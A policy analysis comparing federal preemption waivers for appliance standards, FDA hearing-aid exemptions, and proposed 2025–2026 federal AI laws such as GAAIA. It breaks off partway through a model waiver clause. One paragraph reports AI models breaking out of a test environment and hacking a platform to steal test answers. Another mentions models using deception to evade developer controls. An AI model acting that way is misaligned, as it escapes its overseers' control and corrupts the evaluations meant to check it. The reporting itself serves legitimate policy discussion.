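The Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers (2006) told the Department that the petition failed every test in the statute. Its members sold washers nationwide and feared that other states would follow California in asking for waivers. Other western states were also short of water, so if the Department found California's situation unusual, it might have to find theirs unusual too. Trade groups therefore wanted the Department to compare California with other states and regions.

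The commission replied that the statute says "the United States generally". The Department agreed and compared the state with national averages. If it had compared the state with other dry states, one state's problem could have disqualified another's. The Department said it would consider the risk of many different state standards when assessing the burden on manufacturers, but no other state had applied.

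Manufacturers also argued that a state standard would hurt smaller companies most. The association estimated that a new model would cost most manufacturers more than $40–50 million, regardless of how many they sold, and GE said its market share was too small to recover such an investment. Some companies might leave California instead. The association expected consumers to repair their old washers rather than buy more expensive ones, which would cut shipments to the state by 20 percent from 2010 to 2012.

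California answered that the number of companies selling washers in the United States had grown over the previous five years, and that more efficient models had come onto the market since the 2001 federal standards. That growth showed companies could adapt to a national standard, but it was weaker evidence that they could adapt to a separate standard for one state, where a manufacturer has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of a redesign.

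The association put the industry's total loss at between $100 million and $641 million. The higher figure slightly exceeded the association's own estimate of what the whole industry was worth. The Department found that the association hadn't justified the figures in its model, which seemed to assume more new production than California could absorb in a year. Opponents had therefore failed to prove a significant national burden. Neither side had adequately supported its cost estimates, and each lost on the issue it had to prove. But California needed to win on both issues, so the manufacturers could block the state's limits despite losing on the national burden.

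### The Ninth Circuit's decision

The commission asked the Department to reconsider in January 2007. The Department didn't respond within thirty days, so its rules treated the request as denied, and the commission went to the Ninth Circuit. In *California Energy Commission v. Department of Energy* (2009), the court set the refusal aside in an opinion by Judge William Canby, finding all three of the Department's reasons arbitrary.

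On timing, it pointed out that under California's regulations the limits would take effect only when a waiver did. The Department could have tested the state's evidence against a date three years after when it was likely to decide. The Department had taken a year to rule, and no state could have predicted the exact date.

The court also rejected the Department's complaint about missing data. California's rulemaking record included a study for Pacific Gas and Electric, a large California utility, with the cost analysis that the Department said was missing. The Department had told the public in its notice where to find that record online. Its regulations allowed it to accept a petition as complete only if the petition contained enough information for a decision, and it had accepted this one.

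Canby wrote that the Department had considered which top-loaders manufacturers could sell in 2006, although the limit would apply in 2010. Top-loaders had to become only about 5 percent more efficient by then. The Department also hadn't addressed the utility's testimony that the limit was unlikely to reduce consumers' choice. The court accepted that the Department might use its expertise to predict that manufacturers couldn't improve their machines in time, but the Department would have to explain why.

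California asked the court to order a waiver. The court declined and sent the petition back to the Department, because the Department still had to decide whether the evidence was good enough. The ruling required the Department to read California's evidence but left the burden of proof on the state.

In the same case, the Department argued that California should have gone to a trial court first, because the law sends challenges to certain rules straight to the appeals courts and the refusal was an order. The Ninth Circuit heard the case because it considered the refusal similar enough to rulemaking. Under the U.S. Code, the Department grants a waiver by prescribing a "rule", so it would be harder to argue that a grant is an order, and therefore outside the Congressional Review Act, than it was for EPA's waivers. But the act still excludes rules of particular applicability.

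California's limits seem never to have taken effect under a waiver. The second limit was due to start only two months after the court's ruling. Even if the Department had granted a waiver on the day of the ruling, the three-year delay would have lasted until October 2012. The Department of Energy's *State Petitions*, a list of documents archived that month, includes the 2006 refusal and the state's request for reconsideration but no new decision after the ruling.

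### Massachusetts and its furnaces

In October 2009, three weeks before the Ninth Circuit ruled, Massachusetts asked the Department to let it require that new indoor gas furnaces turn at least 90 percent of their fuel's energy into heat. The federal minimum was 78 percent. In 2006, the Department had written that states with above-average heating needs "would seem to have the best prospects" of a waiver for furnaces.

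The Department of Energy nevertheless refused the petition in *Energy Conservation Program for Consumer Products* (2010). It agreed that Massachusetts's demand for heating, measured by outdoor temperatures, was 38 percent above the national average, but noted that households with gas used only 7 percent more of it. Residential gas prices were 30 percent above average, but local utilities paid only 3 percent more than average, so taxes and surcharges probably explained part of the difference. Massachusetts also had many rented homes, whose owners had little reason to pay for furnaces that cut their tenants' bills. The Department replied that these homes were mostly apartments, which needed less gas.

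The Department was stricter with Massachusetts than it had been with California. In 2006 it said that California's low water use per person didn't offset the state's large total demand. In 2010 it counted Massachusetts's modest gas use per household against the state, although it thought energy efficiency partly explained that low use. It also compared Massachusetts with Connecticut, although in 2006 it had insisted on national averages.

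Massachusetts argued that it needed the standard to meet its own climate and efficiency laws. The Department wouldn't count obligations that a state imposed on itself. Any state could pass such a law and then cite it as an unusual circumstance, so accepting the argument would have made the test almost meaningless. But the Department's position also means that a state can't qualify by showing that its voters want more protection than other Americans do.

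The manufacturers' objections were weaker than in California's case. Their trade association's figures showed that 80 percent of the gas furnaces shipped to Massachusetts already met the proposed standard, and the Department concluded that a waiver was unlikely to harm the industry. It still denied the waiver, partly because it was considering a 90 percent standard for all northern states that could start in May 2013, five months before a waiver could apply.

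In June 2011 the Department issued new federal furnace standards, which the American Public Gas Association (2014) challenged in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy Efficiency* (2014) still covered the debate over regional furnace standards in November 2014. The Department had denied Massachusetts a waiver partly because of a federal alternative that turned out to be much less certain than the Department had suggested.

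### Whether the Department has ever granted a waiver

Official records show no waiver granted since 1987. The Department of Energy described California's petition as the first since the law changed, and its 2010 notice mentioned no other petition before Massachusetts's. The Department's *State Petitions for Exemption from Federal Preemption* lists only these two. The records do not show whether any state received a waiver under the easier test before 1987.

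The difference between the Energy Department's waiver statute and EPA's probably explains the Energy Department's refusals better than politics does. EPA must grant a waiver unless it finds a reason to refuse, whereas the Energy Department may grant one only if the state proves its case. Legal Planet's *A red-letter day for washing machines* described the California refusal as a sign of how determined the Bush administration's Energy Department was to prevent state regulation. But the Obama administration also refused Massachusetts, a year after its EPA had granted California's greenhouse-gas waiver.

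The burden of proof probably decided the Massachusetts petition. Opponents hadn't shown a national burden, and the Department didn't find that any kind of furnace would become unavailable in the state. Massachusetts would probably have won under a test like section 209(b)'s.

In 1979 the D.C. Circuit thought it sensible to put the burden of proof on carmakers because they knew best what they could build. The appliance law puts that burden on the state, even for facts that manufacturers know better. California had to estimate the cost of an efficient washer to prove its case, although washer manufacturers knew more about that cost. It is reasonable to ask a state for evidence about its own water supply and the cost of a rebate program, because it knows more about those than manufacturers do.

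A petition with excellent evidence can still fail if the state's interests aren't unusual. The Department of Energy wrote that if much of the country faced drought and overdrawn water supplies, California's interests wouldn't be substantially different from those of other states. A worsening shortage could therefore weaken a state's case for a waiver if it spread to other states.

Two petitions are too few to show how a stronger application would fare, and the strict test may not be the only reason states have filed so few. Ross notes that the Department can't weaken an existing federal standard, so states need waivers less as a backstop than California did with cars. A state also has to wait at least three years after a waiver is granted before its standard takes effect, and by then a new federal standard may have made the state's unnecessary.

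## FDA exemptions for state medical-device rules

A state that wants its own rule for a medical device can qualify for a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exemption simply because the rule is stricter than the federal one. The Energy Department, by contrast, refused Massachusetts a furnace waiver partly because it didn't think the state's heating needs were unusual enough. From 1980 the FDA let at least nine states and the District of Columbia keep some of their rules on hearing aids. It removed all of those exemptions in 2022, after rewriting the federal hearing-aid rules.

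### Two grounds joined by "or"

Congress expanded FDA's power over medical devices in 1976, mainly because of dangerous products such as the Dalkon Shield. Two million American women had used this contraceptive device, and witnesses linked it to deaths and illness. The same law added section 521 to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 521(a) preempts a state or local requirement for a device if it is "different from, or in addition to" a federal one and concerns the device's safety, its effectiveness or anything else the federal requirement covers.

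FDA considers a state rule preempted only when a specific federal requirement applies to the same device. General laws such as electrical codes stay in force, as do state licenses for doctors and pharmacists.

Section 521(b), which appears in the U.S. Code's *State and local requirements respecting devices*, allows FDA to exempt a state requirement on either of two grounds:

- the requirement is "more stringent" than the federal one;
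- "compelling local conditions" make it necessary, and complying with it wouldn't put the device in violation of federal law.

Under section 521(b), a state with a stricter rule doesn't have to show local need, because the two grounds for exemption are joined by "or". The appliance law requires a state to prove unusual interests however strict its standard is. If section 521(b) covered AI, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would qualify as stricter because it is shorter than 15 days. A state would have to show local need only for a rule that differs from the federal one without being stricter, such as a differently worded warning.

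The condition about violating federal law applies only to the second ground. But an exemption on either ground leaves the federal requirement in force, so manufacturers must still comply with it.

FDA's procedures are in *Exemptions from Federal Preemption of State and Local Medical Device Requirements*, Part 808 of its regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations. They define both grounds for exemption broadly. A state rule is more stringent if it is more restrictive, or if it is expected to give more protection to people at risk of injury from the device. Compelling local conditions are any circumstances of an area or its population "that justify exemption from preemption", which is nearly circular. FDA (2021) wrote that most, if not all, of the exemptions it had granted rested on the stringency ground.

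### How a state applies

Any state, city or county can apply for an exemption. It must first adopt the requirement in final form, but it can apply before the requirement takes effect. A legislature still considering a bill can ask FDA for an advisory opinion on whether federal law would preempt the bill and whether FDA would propose an exemption.

The application is a letter to the FDA commissioner. For each requirement, the state must provide the following as fully as it can, or explain what is missing:

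- the text, with any available legislative history and court interpretations;
- a comparison with the federal requirements;
- the problem the requirement addresses;
- the ground for exemption, with supporting evidence;
- the likely effects on public health and interstate commerce.

FDA then publishes a proposed regulation granting or refusing the exemption, takes written comments and lets anyone request an oral hearing. It issues its final decision as a regulation too. FDA can exempt one part of a state law, refuse another and attach conditions. Part 808 sets no deadline for the decision, but a state can ask FDA to hurry if a lawsuit over its rule is pending.

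Part 808 also requires FDA to refuse an exemption that it thinks wouldn't serve public health, and FDA must consider how much the state's rule could hamper trade between states. FDA can therefore refuse an exemption even if the state meets one of the two grounds in the statute.

An exemption lasts until FDA revokes it through another regulation. FDA can do this if a new federal requirement serves the same purpose, if the original ground no longer holds or if the state breaks a condition. It can also revoke an exemption that it no longer considers good for public health. That gives a new administration more discretion to revoke than the appliance law does, under which the Energy Department can withdraw a waiver only after changing the federal standard. The state can ask for its exemption back if the reasons for revoking it no longer apply.

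EPA decides each California waiver individually and treats its decision as an order. FDA writes its exemptions into the Code of Federal Regulations. It can therefore remove them only through rulemaking, but being codified also makes them easier to treat as rules under the Congressional Review Act.

### The hearing-aid decisions

In February 1977, FDA issued national rules on the labeling and sale of hearing aids. Buyers first needed a medical evaluation from a physician, but adults could waive it after being told that FDA thought having the evaluation was in their best health interest. Massachusetts passed a stricter law in January 1978, according to *Com. of Mass. v. Hayes* (Coffin 1982), the appeals court's decision in the dispute that followed. The state allowed waivers only for people whose religious beliefs kept them from consulting a physician. It also required every buyer to have a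 hearing test by a physician or an audiologist (a hearing specialist).

Massachusetts applied for an exemption in June 1978. FDA proposed to refuse it in April 1979, held a public hearing, and published its final decision in October 1980, 28 months after the application.

FDA exempted the hearing-test requirement only for children under 18. It said audiologists were specially qualified to help with a child's language development and education. For adults, it thought the main danger was that someone would buy a hearing aid instead of getting needed medical treatment. A medical evaluation would prevent that, but FDA saw no evidence that a hearing test would reduce any health risk from the device. It also saw no evidence that only physicians and audiologists could measure hearing loss. The test might make hearing aids more expensive, although FDA called the evidence on cost "conflicting and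 inconclusive".

Massachusetts said that sellers were widely abusing the federal waiver rule. FDA surveyed state officials, and of the 39 states that replied, only Massachusetts reported major problems, which it hadn't documented. FDA wanted to keep the waiver for adults who had any personal objection to seeing a doctor or who lived where doctors were scarce.

In the same issue of the Federal Register, dated October 10, 1980, FDA exempted hearing-aid rules in Connecticut, Maine, New Jersey, New Mexico, New York, Ohio and Washington. It often exempted only part of a state's law. Ohio kept its rules on what sellers had to tell buyers but not its rule on medical examinations for children, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). FDA refused exemptions to Minnesota and Mississippi, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). In December 1981 it treated the District of Columbia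 much as it had treated Massachusetts, exempting the hearing-test requirement for children but not for adults.

FDA exempted certain rules in Massachusetts, Ohio, New Jersey and the District of Columbia on the condition that these jurisdictions use the definition of a "used hearing aid" in FDA's labeling regulation.

### Massachusetts in court

Massachusetts sued, arguing that Congress had set the tests for an exemption and that FDA had no authority to add a public-health test. In October 1982 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled for FDA. Chief Judge Coffin relied on the statute's word "may", which gave FDA discretion even when a state rule was more stringent. He accepted that the law might require FDA to favor restricting access to dangerous devices, but he thought FDA could reasonably consider cost and availability for hearing aids.

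The court also put the burden of proof on the state. If a device was already safe and effective, the state had to show that its extra requirement would benefit public health. FDA didn't have to show that the Massachusetts law would raise prices or obstruct commerce.

Massachusetts objected that this approach equated the best interest of public health with whatever FDA already required nationally. The objection has some force, since any stricter state rule goes beyond what FDA has chosen to require. Coffin answered that FDA had considered and rejected these same requirements when it wrote the national rules, and that Massachusetts had offered no new evidence. FDA had also exempted other states' rules, so it wasn't refusing every request. But Coffin noticed a gap in FDA's reasoning, which relied on state licensing to ensure that hearing-aid sellers were competent even though Massachusetts had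 chosen not to license them.

The word "or" makes it easy for a state to qualify, but "may" lets FDA refuse a state that does. Section 209(b) uses "shall", so EPA cannot refuse a state that qualifies. The First Circuit also deferred to FDA's reading of the law. Courts are now less willing to defer in this way, but they would still have to give effect to "may".

### What FDA changed in 2022

In 2017 Congress told FDA to create a category of over-the-counter hearing aids for adults with mild to moderate hearing loss. The law's own preemption clause overrides state requirements that are specific to hearing products, differ from FDA's rules for over-the-counter aids, and would restrict or interfere with the sale or use of those aids. The clause expressly covers any requirement to involve a licensed professional and has no exemption process.

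FDA proposed the new rules in October 2021, received more than 1,000 comments and published the final version on August 17, 2022, as *Medical Devices; Ear, Nose, and Throat Devices; Establishing Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids*. It wanted to make hearing aids easier to get, because only about a fifth of the people who could benefit from one sought help. FDA estimated the benefits at about $63 million a year, from savings for people who weren't buying cheaper aids online, either because state regulations prevented it or because they didn't shop there.

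All other hearing aids became prescription devices. FDA repealed the 1977 conditions for sale, including the medical evaluation and its waiver. It had generally stopped enforcing most of these conditions in late 2016. FDA also replaced the labeling rules, then deleted its earlier decisions on state hearing-aid rules, both exemptions and refusals. The only entries left in Part 808 are refusals to California that weren't solely about hearing aids.

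The effect on a state's rule depended on what had happened to the federal rule behind it.

| State rule | Federal change | Result for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for selling prescription aids | FDA repealed its own conditions | Can generally enforce the rule without an exemption, even if FDA had refused one |
| Labels for prescription aids | FDA replaced its labeling rules | Needs a new exemption if its rule differs from the new federal one |
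| Restrictions on selling over-the-counter aids | The 2017 preemption clause applied | Can't enforce the rule or get an exemption |

Rhode Island had a law requiring hearing-aid buyers to get a physician's certificate of need. FDA had refused to exempt the law from federal preemption. In 2022 the state's own health department asked FDA to keep the refusal, because the certificate would add cost and delay. FDA replied that keeping it would have no effect. The federal conditions for sale were gone, so federal law no longer preempted the certificate requirement for prescription aids. The 2017 law still preempted it for over-the-counter aids.

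Another commenter warned that other dormant state laws would become enforceable again and obstruct sales. FDA agreed that states could now enforce such laws for prescription aids. It repealed the federal conditions anyway because it no longer considered them necessary for safety.

An association of state attorneys general worried, by contrast, that people could read the proposal as repealing virtually every exemption since 1980, including those unrelated to over-the-counter hearing aids, which would cause confusion and needless lawsuits. FDA Law Blog's *Papa Can You Hear Me?* counted 41 state attorneys general among the commenters. FDA left the preemption provisions as they were, answering that deleting an exemption didn't by itself preempt the state's rule. But the attorneys general were right about the confusion. On October 13, four days before the rule took effect, FDA (2022) wrote to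 state officials because it had learned that "there may be some confusion" about it.

Commenters also worried that buyers would lose the right to return a hearing aid. Many states grant that right through their rules for licensed sellers, but states can no longer require a license to sell over-the-counter aids, so people who buy from unlicensed sellers may lose it. FDA declined to create a federal right of return, saying that safety and effectiveness didn't require one. It thought federal law would usually leave a reasonable state return period, such as 60 days, in place because the period would encourage people to try a hearing aid. When another commenter asked FDA to consider exemptions for over-the-counter aids, the agency said Congress had given it no power to grant them.

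### Why the exemptions lapsed

FDA based each exemption on a comparison between a particular state provision and the federal requirement in force at the time. It reasoned that a change to either could make the comparison out of date, and by 2021 it knew that several states had also amended their laws. For example, the condition about used hearing aids referred to a definition in one paragraph of a labeling regulation that FDA removed in 2022.

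FDA didn't have to find that the exempted state rules had failed or harmed anyone before withdrawing their exemptions, though it did invite states to explain why an exemption should still apply. Losing the exemption had no effect on most state rules about selling prescription hearing aids, because those rules were no longer preempted. They had needed exemptions only because FDA had set its own conditions.

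The labeling rules show the greater risk, which is that a state's exemption may lapse when an agency replaces one standard with a similar one, even though the preemption continues. If it lapses, a state whose rule is still stricter has to apply again, and Massachusetts waited 28 months for its first answer. If a federal AI agency shortened a 15-day reporting deadline to ten days, New York's 72-hour deadline would still be stricter, but an exemption from the 15-day rule might not carry over. An agency that updated its AI standards every year or two could leave a state reapplying almost continuously.

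## Federal AI bills of 2025 and 2026 and the place of a waiver in them

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 had no waiver process. The sponsors' summary of GAAIA, the House discussion draft of June 2026, lists none either, although the draft would set up an agency that could run one.

### The 2025 moratorium

The moratorium was section 43201(c) of an early version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. For ten years, it would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". A later compromise shortened the ban to five years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove it from the bill.

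In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) objects that the moratorium had none of the usual means of sharing power with the states, such as waivers or matching grants. The moratorium would also have shut the states out before Congress had set any federal standard.

A waiver from the moratorium would have been hard to design because the moratorium put no duties on AI developers. Section 209(b) requires a comparison of California's standards with EPA's, and FDA compared each state's hearing-aid law with its own rules. Under the moratorium, a state would have had no federal standard to exceed, so a federal official would have had to decide only whether the state's rule was a good idea. EPA may not make that judgment about California's standards.

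Hung suggests that courts might have held the lack of a waiver against the moratorium, but that seems doubtful. The Supreme Court requires Congress to regulate private companies if it wants to stop states from doing so, and the moratorium arguably failed that test. A waiver wouldn't have fixed the problem, because companies would still have had no federal duties.

### What GAAIA would require of developers

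*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes GAAIA as a compromise between its two sponsors. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, accepted new federal duties for AI developers. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had wanted more oversight of AI, accepted a ban on state laws about model development. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to support the bill.

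Section 111 of the draft takes some of its wording almost directly from California's SB 53. Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework. All frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and notify CAISI of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the maximum fine as $1 million a day.

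The Future of Privacy Forum found several differences between GAAIA and the state laws. A frontier developer with $50 million or less in revenue would have no duties under GAAIA, while the state laws set no such minimum. GAAIA's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than the states' in one respect, because it doesn't require that anyone was harmed. But it leaves out a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, which all three state laws include. A state that kept its own reporting rule would therefore be stricter than the federal government on some points and more lenient on others.

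A case from July 2026 illustrates how the federal duty would work. OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test's answers. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post from the Canary Institute, concludes that GAAIA would have required a confidential report within 15 days but would have let OpenAI keep using the models. The state laws might have required even less, since they count a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

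GAAIA could also be stricter than the states about what companies publish. Bullock cites Elon Musk's xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a cursory framework. California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under GAAIA, the Commerce Department could set rules on the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of these documents.

Section 112 would require each large frontier developer to have an audit within a year of the law's enactment and another every six months. CAISI could order extra ones, for example after an incident. Illinois will require only one audit a year. The federal auditors would also judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, which Illinois's auditors won't. GAAIA counts a developer's safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

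CAISI would license the auditors and could revoke their licenses, which Illinois's law doesn't provide for. Bullock thinks this matters because developers choose and pay their auditors, who would compete to be the least troublesome if no regulator set standards. He also points out that the federal version would let CAISI penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but might not let it make the developer fix what the auditor found.

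Section 102 would turn CAISI into a regulator. Besides licensing auditors, CAISI would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary security standards. It would leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no regulatory role, but stay in the Commerce Department, and the Secretary of Commerce would appoint its director. Congress would authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees and pay technical experts above the normal government scale.

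According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Sections 111 and 112 and the ban on state laws would all expire after three years.

### Which state laws GAAIA would block

Under section 121, states couldn't pass, keep or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. Development means what a developer does before deploying the model, including setting its training objectives, training it and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that states therefore couldn't require companies to test their models before releasing them.

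The section would take away state legislatures' power to write rules for developers, with three main exceptions. States could still enforce laws of general applicability, such as ordinary fraud laws, and laws about what happens after a model is deployed. They would also keep any authority that GAAIA gives them. State attorneys general, for example, could choose to receive the incident reports and audits and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

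The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are the clearest targets of the federal ban. Bullock expects it to reach much further, because courts tend to look at what a state law does rather than how the legislature worded it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs, because the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which states may not regulate in that way.

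If courts read GAAIA similarly, Bullock thinks it would almost certainly block a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also block child-safety rules for chatbots if companies could meet them only by changing how they train their models. No existing preemption law contains the words "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how much they cover.

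GAAIA has no child-safety rules of its own. If a waiver required a state rule to be stricter than its federal counterpart, state child-safety laws would have nothing to exceed, just as under the moratorium. FDA avoids this problem with medical devices by treating a state rule as preempted only if a specific federal requirement covers the same device. Congress could limit section 121 in the same way, so that states would need waivers only for subjects the federal rules cover.

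Bullock favors something close to this. He thinks states could reasonably give up their laws on audits, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects.

### Where a waiver would fit and who would decide

The exceptions in section 121 apply automatically, and a court would decide if a company and a state disagreed about whether a law fell within one. A waiver would add an exception for laws that regulate model development but that a federal official has approved. Congress could add it without rewriting the ban, because the draft already protects authority it gives to states. A new section could give a state authority to enforce a stricter rule once its waiver application was approved.

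CAISI's director would be the natural choice to decide waiver requests, because the director would receive the incident reports and audits and so would know whether developers could manage a shorter deadline or a more demanding audit. The Secretary of Commerce, who would write the detailed rules under section 111, could decide instead. The choice may matter less than it seems, since the Secretary appoints the director. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, who was Secretary when Bullock wrote, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. A state applying to either official would have wanted a statute like section 209(b), which gives the agency little discretion to refuse.

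According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve another of Obernolte's bills, H.R. 9363, which would give CAISI about $20 million a year but no power to make or enforce rules. Under the bill, CAISI could advise on a state's waiver application, but someone else would have to rule on it.

Time would be a bigger obstacle, because GAAIA's ban on state laws would last three years. EPA took 19 months to approve California's Advanced Clean Cars II, and FDA took 28 months to answer Massachusetts's request about hearing aids. A state that applied on GAAIA's first day would have 17 months left to use its waiver if it waited as long as California did, and eight if it waited as long as Massachusetts. The appliance law's three-year delay between a waiver and the first products it covers would outlast the ban. A waiver clause in GAAIA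 would need a deadline of a few months for deciding requests to be of much use, unless Congress also made the ban longer.

A court could also upset the arrangement by striking down only part of the law. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* points out that GAAIA doesn't say what happens then. Courts normally leave the rest in force. Developers could argue that the duty to publish frameworks and reports violates their freedom of speech. If they won, the ban on state laws might survive without the federal duties that justified it.

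The post recommends a clause that would invalidate the transparency, audit and preemption sections together if any one of them were struck down. That would protect states better than a waiver could. If only the preemption section survived, a waiver would have the same problem as under the moratorium.

### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and the four other members who had supported GAAIA introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as part of the GAAIA framework, with requirements that vary by developer size. The House referred the bill to two committees the same day, and *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) listed no further action by September.

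The FRONTIER Act's sponsors describe it as a national framework for developing and deploying advanced models. GAAIA left deployment mostly to the states. If Congress preempted state laws on deployment too, states would need a waiver for many more of their rules, including some about how companies offer chatbots to the public.

Meanwhile, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, summarizes what Reuters had learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and a company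 could challenge that decision in federal court.

The bill would also override state AI laws. By mid-September the senators had not published the text, so nobody outside the talks could check whether it would let states apply for an exception.

A waiver would be harder to apply to a duty of care than to GAAIA's deadlines. A 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one. If a state told developers exactly how to protect their model weights, it would be less clear whether the rule went beyond a general duty to prevent catastrophes or only specified one way to meet it. But if the federal government could block dangerous models itself, states would have less reason to ask for permission to impose their own release bans, at least as long as they trusted it to use that power.

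### The case for AI waivers

Hung recommends waivers as one of several ways to give states a role in regulating AI. Congress could also set national minimums that states may exceed, or offer model laws for states to adopt. Hung's example of a national minimum comes from the Clean Air Act's rules on state air-quality plans, not from the act's waiver for California.

Hung models AI waivers on those in Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes that the federal government and the states run together. A Medicaid waiver lets a state try an approach that federal rules wouldn't otherwise allow, subject to later review. Hung argues that AI waivers could likewise let states test safeguards against hiring discrimination or bias in crime-prediction software, and that Congress could then use the results to make national policy. Hung would have an agency such as NIST set technical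 standards and coordinate the states' work.

Medicaid is an imperfect model for frontier AI because a state with a Medicaid waiver changes a program that it runs itself, and most of the people affected live there. AI developers sell nationwide, so a waiver for rules on model development would be closer to California's, which lets the state regulate private companies that sell cars across the country.

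Hung's examples also mostly concern the use of AI, which GAAIA would largely leave to the states to regulate. A state wouldn't need a waiver to regulate an employer's use of hiring software, but it might need one to regulate how developers train or test that software. Hung was responding to the moratorium, which would have blocked both kinds of law, so the article makes a stronger case for waivers under a ban that broad than under GAAIA.

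A waiver might still address some criticisms of GAAIA. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption. DLA Piper noted that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". A waiver could let a state restore some of the protection its residents had lost to a weaker federal rule. But the state would first have to persuade the Commerce Department, and this arrangement would probably not satisfy opponents such as the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, which responded to GAAIA with a "hard no".

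### Whether one state should set national policy

Supporters of GAAIA want a single national standard for developing models. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". She thought such a patchwork would make it harder for American companies to compete while doing little for consumers.

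A waiver would largely meet Houchin's objection. States couldn't depart from the national rule without approval, and Congress could add a copying rule like the one for cars, so that developers would never face more than two versions of a duty.

A waiver does less to answer a related complaint, that one large state could set policy for everyone. California's car standards spread because other states copied them, but an AI rule could spread even if no other state copied it, because developers might find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere. People in Ohio would then be affected by a rule made by legislators they can't vote out.

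Ohio would need a federal official's consent to exceed the federal AI standard, and how much a waiver provision helps the state depends on the test for granting that consent. Congress could borrow the appliance law's condition that a state rule must not significantly burden manufacturers nationwide. That condition wouldn't rule out every waiver, since washing machine makers failed to prove that California's rule would impose such a burden.

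A condition like that would treat different AI rules differently, which seems right. People in Ohio lose almost nothing if New York receives an incident report on day three instead of day fifteen, but if New York bans a model's release and the developer abandons the model, people in Ohio can't use it either.

Obernolte and Trahan made another argument for national rules in an op-ed that DLA Piper quotes: "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." But a stricter rule for frontier models in one state may protect people in every state, because if a state's audit leads a developer to fix a dangerous model, everyone who uses the model benefits. The benefits of a state's rule can therefore spread as widely as its costs, and a fair waiver test would have to count both.

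### Bullock's concern about a 2026 framework

Bullock calls GAAIA's federal framework the best anyone has publicly introduced, but he thinks the draft would do more harm than good because it preempts too much. He worries more about preempting the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 than about preempting existing ones. As models become more capable and their risks harder to deny, he expects states to pass laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. Because Congress has found it much harder than the states to pass AI laws, he fears that GAAIA would lock in "a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework indefinitely".

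The three-year limit makes "indefinitely" sound too strong. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* argues that in 2029 whichever side likes the deal less could let it lapse. But the federal transparency and audit duties would lapse too, so members of Congress who valued them might also agree to extend the preemption. The framework could also change somewhat without a new law. From 2028, CAISI's director would recommend updates to the key definitions every year, and the Commerce Department could tighten its rules on what developers publish.

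Bullock wants Congress to narrow the preemption and to displace state laws one issue at a time. He doesn't propose a waiver, but one can infer from his argument that a waiver would reduce the risk he describes. If a new danger appeared in 2028, a state could ask to regulate it without waiting for Congress to amend GAAIA, and CAISI could learn from the state's experience before the law came up for renewal.

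A waiver would probably help most when a state wants to go further on duties that GAAIA already contains, such as reporting deadlines and audits. It would help less with a danger nobody had foreseen in 2026, because the federal law might have no rule for the state to exceed. The state would also be applying to the department that had failed to update its own rules. Narrower preemption would avoid both problems, but it would give developers less of the uniformity that Obernolte sought in return for the federal duties.

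## Three state AI rules tested against a waiver clause

If Congress copied the Clean Air Act's waiver into an AI law, New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports would pass most of the tests. It would fail the test of local need, because no state has an AI problem of its own as California did with smog in Los Angeles. A ban on releasing dangerous models would risk failing several tests, and it would either do little for the state that passed it or set the rule for the whole country.

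### A model clause

The following illustrative clause adapts section 209(b) to a federal law with GAAIA's duties and its ban on state rules about model development.

> (1) After public notice and a hearing, the Director of CAISI shall waive preemption for a State's requirements on frontier developers if the State determines that those requirements, taken together, protect public safety at least as well as the federal ones.
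>
> (2) The Director shall refuse the waiver on finding that:
>
> (A) the State's determination is arbitrary and capricious;
>
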